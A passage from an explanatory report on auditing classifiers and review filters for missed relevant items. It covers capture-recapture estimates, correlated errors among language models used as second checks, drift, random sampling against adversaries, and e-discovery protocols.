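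Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but many then switched to the AI's wrong answer. In the last block, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Sánchez describes a larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, where radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time instead of 82%, and inexperienced ones were right 20% of the time instead of 80%.

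People do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that, after a wrong first opinion, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the opinion came from an AI rather than a person. That comparison does not show how they would have done with no first opinion. For an audit, the safest course is to calculate the bound from labels auditors give before they see anything from the filter. If auditors may revise their labels afterwards, as the expert in the Redgrave study did, the revised figure is a separate result.

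### What two searchers both miss

Suppose a second reviewer checks everything the first one rejected, and each of them alone misses 10% of the relevant items. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If two reviewers each have 90% recall and the second catches only half of what the first missed, both miss 5% of the relevant items. A manager who knows only their individual recall can't determine how much their misses overlap.

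A second reviewer can be useful even when the two reviewers share some errors. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, across 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers and blinded second readers found another 82. The first readers' recall was therefore at most 88%, and lower if both readers missed any cancers. The number they both missed can't be determined from these counts alone.

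Capture-recapture is a method for estimating that number from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. With two searchers, A finds *a* relevant items, B finds *b*, and *m* items are on both lists. B has therefore found a share *m*/*a* of A's items. If B found the same share of all relevant items, then

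estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

With this method, nobody has to read the excluded pool, but it overestimates recall when some items are hard for both searchers to find. Suppose there are 100 relevant items, and neither searcher can find 20 of them because they use unfamiliar wording. Each searcher finds 60 of the other 80, and 45 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together they have found 75 items, so recall appears to be 75/80, or 94%, when it is really 75%. The searchers were independent on the 80 items they could find, so the method estimated that number correctly, but the overlap between their lists gives no sign of the other 20.

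In the Córdoba screening trial described earlier, the standard strategy found 198 cancers, the AI strategy found 228, and both found 174. Capture-recapture gives a total of about 259, only seven more than the 252 the trial found. But if interval cancers later appeared at the rate seen in the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, there would be about 48 among Córdoba's 31,301 women. Some of those would be new tumours, and the two programmes differ, but seven is probably far too low an estimate of the cancers that both strategies missed. Both relied on the same images, so neither could find a cancer that did not show up on them.

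Searchers who look in different places cause the opposite error. If each finds 60 of 100 relevant items but only 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 120. Together they have found 90, so recall appears to be 75% when it is 90%. A team that deliberately combines a keyword search with a very different model may underestimate its recall this way.

A random sample of the items that neither searcher selected avoids the assumption but requires more reading. In the example with invisible items, the capture-recapture estimate is five remaining relevant items, but there are 25. If both searchers passed over 9,900 items, a team would have to read about 1,100 of them and find none relevant to rule out 25 or more misses. The overlap between searchers is still useful as an early warning. Similar searchers tend to make recall look too high, so if the recall estimated from their overlap is still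 low, the team knows it has more work to do.

### When one model audits another

Checking the exclusions with a second language model costs little, but it works only if the second model catches what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

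These figures show shared misconceptions, but they do not directly measure the risk to an audit. A decision between relevant and irrelevant has only one wrong answer, so the risk depends on how often two models misjudge the same item. Three studies from 2026 measured this with a correlation, which is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to decide how one sentence relates to another, such as whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model set-ups to check labels for products in online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with five much smaller models that anyone can download, each used with two kinds of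 prompt.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 set-ups | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 set-ups of 5 small models | 0.18 | 3.8 |

The last column comes from a standard formula for *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ:

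equivalent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Human annotators' votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of items that divided people.

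Each of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. Mistakes in the reference answers may explain some of this excess. Two models with 8% error rates and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors are both wrong on about 4.8% of items. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and both models got those items right, those items would make up more than half of their apparent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the reference answers made little difference, but they report this for the small models, whose errors are far more common.

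A correlation this high would make an audit badly overestimate recall. Suppose a filter finds 900 of 1,000 relevant items, and the auditing model finds 90% of relevant items in general. If the auditing model's errors were independent of the filter's, it would find 90 of the filter's 100 misses, and the team would estimate recall at 91%. With a correlation of 0.56, it would find only about 40, and the estimate would be 96%. Correcting for the auditing model's general recall of 90% would hardly help, because its recall on the filter's misses is only about 40%. Kim and colleagues observed the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader gave less accurate models inflated scores because it marked shared errors as correct.

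Adding more models of the same kind brings little improvement. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a different family helped more than a different prompt. But in Hossain and colleagues' study, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between those from the same company. The correlation between leading and small models' errors was only 0.07. On these figures, a leading model and a small one that is wrong 34% of the time would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The weaker model could be the better second check, although it would raise many more false alarms.

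In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When the aim is to find misses, people should therefore read everything that any model flags, not only what most of them flag. They still need the random sample of unflagged items described earlier, because there will be some relevant items that no model flags.

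### When future items are different

A lawsuit usually involves a fixed collection of documents. Random sampling makes the audited documents representative of the rest, so the certificate requires no assumption about future documents. A screening programme or a bank receives new items every day, and last year's recall applies to them only if they resemble last year's items.

The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that every order in which the past and future items could have arrived is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes a future item from a past one except its position. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than requiring each item to be an independent draw from the same source.

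Conformal risk control uses exchangeability to set a cut-off from labelled examples, so that expected misses stay below a chosen limit. Suppose a team has 19 relevant items, drawn at random, and sets the cut-off at the lowest of their scores. If the next relevant item is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It falls below the cut-off only if it has the lowest score, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. More generally, with *n* labelled relevant items, the cut-off may exclude *k* of them as long as

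(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit on expected misses

With 99 labelled relevant items and a limit of 5%, it may exclude four.

This guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it holds on average over all the samples the team might have drawn. With 19 items, the filter has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of missing more than 5% of future relevant items and a 14% chance of missing more than 10%. To have 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, the team needs the 59 relevant items calculated earlier.

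The labelled items must also come from the whole stream. If the team takes them from reviewers' past finds, every item will have already scored high enough to pass the old filter, and the new cut-off will be too high. At 1% prevalence, reviewers must read about 1,900 randomly chosen items to find 19 relevant ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that general methods of this kind do not settle how many labels a filter needs or where those labels should come from.

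No calculation on past data can show that future items will be exchangeable with past ones. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or staff may start to describe incidents in different words. Statisticians call such changes drift, whether they are gradual or sudden. People who work with a system may not notice when it starts to fail. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

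The main answer is to repeat the audit. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Price for experts to audit random samples over time once medical AI products are on the market. But small audits detect drift slowly. Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 incident reports a month, of which 1,000 are relevant. A filter excludes 80,000 and has 95% recall. Then a new kind of incident comes to make up 10% of the relevant reports, and the filter catches only 20% of these. Overall recall drops to

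0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%

Misses rise from 50 to 125 a month, but the elusion rate rises only from 0.06% to 0.16%. A monthly sample of 300 excluded reports would contain no misses 83% of the time before the change and 63% of the time after it. Twelve months of samples would contain about two misses on average before the change and six after it. That difference is easier to detect, but by then the filter has missed about 900 more reports than it would have without the change. Pooling a year's samples also hides any change that happened late in the year.

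Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also track changes in prevalence and patient mix. Such monitoring can show a change sooner, and the organisation can respond with a larger audit. It cannot replace the audit, because a drop in the number of relevant items reviewers find could mean either that there are fewer to find or that the filter is missing more of them.

Each audit supports a claim about its own period. An organisation that wants 95% confidence in all 12 monthly bounds together has to allow each a twelfth of the 5% error. To show an elusion rate of at most 1%, it then needs to sample 546 excluded items each month and find no misses, instead of 299. A continuing stream makes it easier to keep design and audit separate, because the team can train on January's audit labels and test the new filter on February's items. How often to audit depends on how quickly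 the items change, and an opponent trying to evade the filter can change them as soon as an audit ends.

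## Adversaries: when someone wants an item to be missed

An adversary causes misses on purpose, unlike ordinary drift, and looks for the filter's weakest points. The author of an item may want the filter to exclude it, as a fraudster does with a transfer or a banned seller with an advertisement. The party running the filter may also prefer not to find certain items, as a company might when it searches its own files for evidence that would help its opponent in a lawsuit. A defence that works against authors can fail against the party running the filter, because an author controls only the item, while that party also controls the training, the cut-off and often the audit.

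### What a secret random sample guarantees

Suppose 800 of the 80,000 transfers that a bank's filter excluded are fraudulent. As calculated earlier, a random sample of 300 of the excluded transfers will contain no fraudulent ones about 5% of the time. This holds even if the fraudsters have learned to get low scores from the filter by disguising transfers as salaries, rent or anything else, because the score plays no part in the draw.

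The bank has to draw the sample after the filter has sorted the transfers, from a pool that nobody can change. If fraudsters knew beforehand that the bank would check every hundredth transfer, they could use the other 99. An employee who learned which transfers the bank had drawn could alter those records before the auditors read them. The bank can prevent this by storing a copy of the records before the draw.

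The sampling method can be public. Fraudsters gain nothing from knowing that every excluded transfer has the same chance of being sampled, as long as they cannot predict which ones the bank will sample.

An opponent who knows a filter's rules can evade it much more easily. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined programs that direct an AI model to search software for security flaws. Their rules for selecting code, checking findings and reporting them caused real flaws to be dropped, even though nobody had tried to hide them. Such rules are often public, so the paper recommends that builders ask how an attacker could exploit each one.

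Unequal chances of selection also help an opponent. Suppose the bank takes 270 of its 300 transfers from the 10,000 that scored closest to the cut-off and only 30 from the other 70,000. If the fraudsters can keep all 800 of their transfers in the larger group, the sample will contain none of them 71% of the time, compared with 5% for a plain random sample. Sampling risky items more heavily, as described earlier, can make an estimate of accidental misses more precise, but equal chances are safer against opponents who can lower their items' scores, because no group is then less likely to be sampled than another.

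### Where the guarantee stops

A bound on the total number of misses gives little protection against a few grave cases. If the bank checks a random 1% of excluded transfers, it will see a single hidden one 1% of the time. If there are 50, the chance that it sees at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

If reviewers check a random 1% of transfers, a person must make 299 before the chance that at least one is checked reaches 95%. Random checks therefore work best against people who make many transfers, especially if finding one leads investigators to others from the same account. Someone who needs to succeed only once faces a 1% risk. To deter a person who weighs only expected gains and losses, the penalty would have to be about 100 times the gain.

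The guarantee also assumes that auditors recognise relevant items when they see them. The correction given earlier divides the limit on the elusion rate by the lowest share of relevant items that auditors would recognise. A team can try to estimate that share when auditors' misses are accidental, but someone who writes an item to deceive both the filter and the auditors can push the share towards zero.

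In that case, a smaller but more thorough audit may be better. Suppose auditors would recognise 10% of disguised transfers if they only read the payment details, and 90% if they also contacted the supposed supplier. If they find no fraud in a quick audit of 300 transfers, the upper limit on the elusion rate is 9.9% at 95% confidence. If they find none in a thorough audit of 60, the limit is 5.4%. Both limits depend on the assumed 10% and 90%, which a new kind of disguise could make wrong.

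Adversaries can also change their behaviour once an audit is over. If the bank audits every January, fraudsters can wait until February. The bank can prevent this by giving each excluded transfer a 1% chance of selection on the day it arrives. The chance that fraudsters get 299 transfers past the filter before the bank selects one is then just under 5%, even if they change their methods every day, because the bank makes a separate random draw for each transfer. This limits how long a large fraud can continue without entering the sample, but the bank cannot use it to predict how many fraudulent transfers the filter will miss next month.

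### Stress-test certificates

A team can also test how the filter responds to disguises that nobody has used yet. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to turn such a test into a certificate.

1. The team fixes the filter and a method of altering items, such as a particular paraphrasing program or a rule for introducing spelling mistakes.
2. It draws relevant items at random and uses the method to make a set of variants of each one.
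3. It runs the filter on all the variants and counts the items for which the filter excludes at least one variant.
4. It also picks one variant of each item at random and counts how many of these the filter excludes.
5. It converts each count into an upper limit with the same exact formula as in an elusion test.

The count in step 3 limits the share of relevant items with any variant that escapes. The count in step 4 limits the average share of variants that escape. If the team tests 300 relevant items and the filter excludes no variants, both limits are

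1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 1.2%

Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

The two limits can be far apart. Suppose the team makes ten variants of each of the 300 items, and for 30 of the items the filter excludes one variant in ten. The share of items with an escaping variant is then 10%, with an upper limit of about 14%. The average escape rate is 1%, with an upper limit of 2.9% if the random picks in step 4 include the expected three excluded variants. The share matters more when authors can try several versions and see which one gets through, while the average matters more when they have one attempt and no feedback. The share tends to rise with the number of variants per item, so a report of it should state that number.

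Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari pick one variant at random, even though the team has already run the filter on all ten, because this gives a simple count to which the exact formula applies. A standard bound based on the average over all the variants would add 7.8 percentage points to the estimate, making it much less useful when escapes are rare.

The certificate covers only the declared method of generating variants. A filter that passes every paraphrase from one program may exclude those from another, or miss the same message when someone sends it as an image. Using an attack program that searches for paraphrases likely to fool a model makes the test harder, but the certificate still doesn't cover a better attack. Someone should also check that the variants remain relevant, because a filter should exclude a paraphrase that has lost the incriminating content.

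The team must draw the 300 at random from all relevant items, not from the filter's past finds, as with the labelled items used to set a cut-off. At 1% prevalence, finding 300 means reading about 30,000 items, although the team can use the same 300 to measure ordinary recall.

### Random checks in banks, tax offices and platforms

Banks use software that raises an alert when a transfer or an account's activity crosses a threshold. In below-the-line testing, analysts also investigate a sample of activity that did not cross it. If they find cases they would have reported to the authorities, the bank has a reason to lower the threshold. These samples often come from just below the threshold, so they can show that it is slightly too high, but they provide little evidence about activity far below it, where a criminal who understands the software would try to stay.

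The US Internal Revenue Service has examined randomly selected tax returns under its National Research Program, whether or not they looked suspicious. Some groups are more likely to be selected, and the agency adjusts its calculations for this. The results help the agency estimate unpaid tax and improve the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

Examiners do not find all hidden income, so the agency adds an estimate of what they missed, based partly on how much more some examiners find than others on similar returns. Income that no examiner could find would not show up in this comparison. Random audits also burden many honest people, and complaints about this contributed to the cancellation of a planned round in the 1990s.

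To estimate how much harmful content they failed to catch, large online platforms have reviewers judge a random sample of views. This gives widely seen content more weight, which makes sense when the harm grows with the audience. But a post with 1,000 views out of a billion has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 views, so the method is very unlikely to find a threat meant for a few people.

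The small constant in Pinterest's method, described earlier, lets low-scoring content enter the sample. A platform that expects people to manipulate scores has reason to increase it, even if that makes the estimate of ordinary violations less precise.

### When the party running the review benefits from a miss

Cormack and Grossman (2015) note in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* that the reviewer in a lawsuit may have little incentive to search as well as possible. They want any choices specific to a topic or collection to be fixed in advance or left to the software, which gives the reviewer fewer opportunities to influence the result.

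Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, looked for ways to make TAR fail, as security researchers do with software. They identified six weak points.

| Weak point | How it can lead to missed documents |
|---|---|
| Training examples | The examples leave out one kind of relevant document, so the model does not learn to find it |
| Document contents | Someone alters or duplicates documents in a way that misleads the model |
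| Combined requests | One model searches for a common topic and a rare one, and the rare one gets lost |
| Stopping point | The review ends before it reaches the most damaging documents |
| Validation | The party reports only overall recall, or labels the validation sample wrongly |
| Past cases | A frequent litigant learns which settings miss which documents and chooses them |

Some of these can happen by accident. To illustrate how labelling can stop too early, Guha and colleagues hid two relevant documents among 1,329 irrelevant emails and gave a simple model one of the two as its starting example. The model confidently misclassified the other until about the 400th round of labelling. This one small demonstration shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

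The evidence on combined requests is also unsettled. Guha and colleagues give an example in which one request covers 100,000 documents and another only 21, so a model trained on both would see very few examples of the smaller topic. In simulations by Cormack and Grossman, however, continuous active learning achieved high recall on every part of a topic. Guha and colleagues want tests on more kinds of data before anyone dismisses the risk.

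An honest random audit counts misses regardless of their cause, so the other side does not have to work out which of these methods a party used. But recall gives every relevant document equal weight, so a party with a reason to hide the most damaging ones can miss them and still meet its target.

Reporting recall separately for each kind of document can reveal some of this. Guha and colleagues describe a search that finds 700 of 800 relevant reports and 50 of 200 relevant emails. Overall recall is 75%, but it is 87.5% for the reports and 25% for the emails. A similar issue arose in Epic's lawsuit against Apple. Epic argued that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. If the calculation included them, Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding 57% of the other relevant documents. The parties had already agreed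 to leave large sets of this kind out of the calculation.

Separate figures do not help with very small categories. In the example with 100,000 documents on one topic and 21 on another, a validation sample containing 385 relevant documents would have only about an 8% chance of including any of the 21. The requesting party would need a targeted search for that topic, which has the limits described earlier.

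### Who draws and labels the sample

A dishonest party can also interfere with the audit. In the earlier collection of 100,000 items, reviewers found 800 relevant documents, and a sample of 2,000 from the 80,000 excluded items contained five more. Each sampled item represents 40 excluded ones, so the filter missed an estimated 200 relevant documents, and estimated recall was 80%. If the party marked three of those five documents irrelevant, the recall estimate would rise to 91%.

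Blind review makes this harder, but a lawyer who knows the case can still recognise a damaging document. A stronger safeguard is to let the other side inspect the sample, including the documents marked irrelevant. Guha and colleagues report that the US Justice Department's antitrust division has model agreements under which its staff review the validation sample. The producing party then has to reveal some irrelevant documents, which may be confidential.

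A party could also secretly draw several samples and report only the best one, which makes a lucky pass more likely. To prevent this, the producing party can first fix the list of excluded documents, and the other side can then supply the seed for the random draw. Either side can repeat the draw and check that it gives the same documents.

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is possible but more limited than many lawyers fear. Deliberately altering documents or training data is already punishable. Many attempts at abuse would succeed only partly, and opponents have other ways to find evidence. In a lawsuit with Qualcomm, for example, Broadcom uncovered discovery abuse through search terms and depositions (interviews under oath). Guha and colleagues worry more about choices that are hard to punish, such as combining requests, stopping early or reporting only overall recall.

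This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on cases in which somebody discovered the problem. Successful concealment leaves no case to study, and Guha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has enough data to say how often parties abuse TAR. They also note that many of the defences require technical expertise, which smaller litigants may lack. These litigants can copy an existing protocol, such as the one from *Broiler Chicken*, at little cost.

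### Protocols that do not rely on honesty

Some computer scientists have tried to design the search so that a party does not benefit from hiding documents. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) describes a procedure for a defendant, a plaintiff and a trusted third party, which could be the court or a company that hosts the defendant's email.

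1. The defendant gives the third party every document and says which ones are relevant.
2. The third party provisionally treats the rest as irrelevant and identifies the critical documents among them. These are the ones whose labels it could not work out even if it knew the correct label of every other document.
3. The plaintiff receives the documents that the defendant called relevant, along with the critical ones, and labels them all.
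4. The court settles any disagreements.
5. The third party sends the plaintiff every other document that could still be relevant, given the settled labels.

The third party can work out labels because the method assumes that a linear classifier separates relevant from irrelevant documents perfectly. In the simplest case, each document has a single score, and everything above some unknown cut-off is relevant. Suppose the top 12 of 100 documents are relevant. If the defendant reports all 12, the only critical document is the 13th. The plaintiff receives these 13 documents and sees that the 13th is irrelevant, which proves that the 87 below it are irrelevant too.

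If the defendant reports only the top ten, the 11th becomes the critical document, and the plaintiff sees that it is relevant. Nothing then proves that any lower document is irrelevant, so the plaintiff receives all 100. If the defendant omits only the fifth, no cut-off fits the reported labels, and the third party again hands over all 100.

Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the plaintiff always receives every relevant document. They also prove that an honest defendant discloses as few irrelevant documents as any procedure with this guarantee allows, and that lying can never reduce that number. The minimum may still be large, because software usually represents text with many numbers rather than one score, and many irrelevant documents can then be critical.

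The proof also assumes that both sides can judge relevance correctly and that the court resolves every dispute correctly. The Irish reviews described earlier showed that even lawyers with the same briefing often disagree. For a large collection, the parties would use the procedure only on a sample and train a classifier on the resulting labels. With a suitable training method, this produces the same classifier as honest labels for the whole sample would. That classifier can still miss relevant documents outside the sample, so the parties would need an audit as well.

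In *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols*, Dong, Hartline and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of perfect separation and allow for labelling mistakes. They build the checks into continuous active learning and compare the result with simply giving the plaintiff every document that the defendant's reviewers read, which also makes the review accountable. On document collections from a 2009 evaluation of legal search, the new protocol disclosed up to 75% fewer irrelevant documents, with recall at most 10% lower.

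These experiments simulated a defendant who reported labels truthfully, so they measure the burden the protocol places on an honest party, not how well it resists a dishonest one. The evidence for resistance is a proof that, when each document has a single score, recall on the training documents stays close to that of the best possible cut-off whatever the defendant does. If even the best cut-off misses many relevant documents, the protocol will too. Dong and colleagues do not prove the same for documents represented by many numbers, as they are in real systems.

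For now, a jointly inspected random sample is easier to use. It works with any model, needs no third party to hold all the files, and reveals no irrelevant documents except those in the sample. Unlike the 2022 protocol, it cannot guarantee that the plaintiff receives every relevant document. Both approaches require the defendant to put all its documents into the collection at the start. If an employee has deleted messages, or the company has left a phone out of the search, the missing messages are in neither the reviewed documents nor the excluded pool. The other side can learn of them only from evidence outside the collection, such as the recipient's copy.
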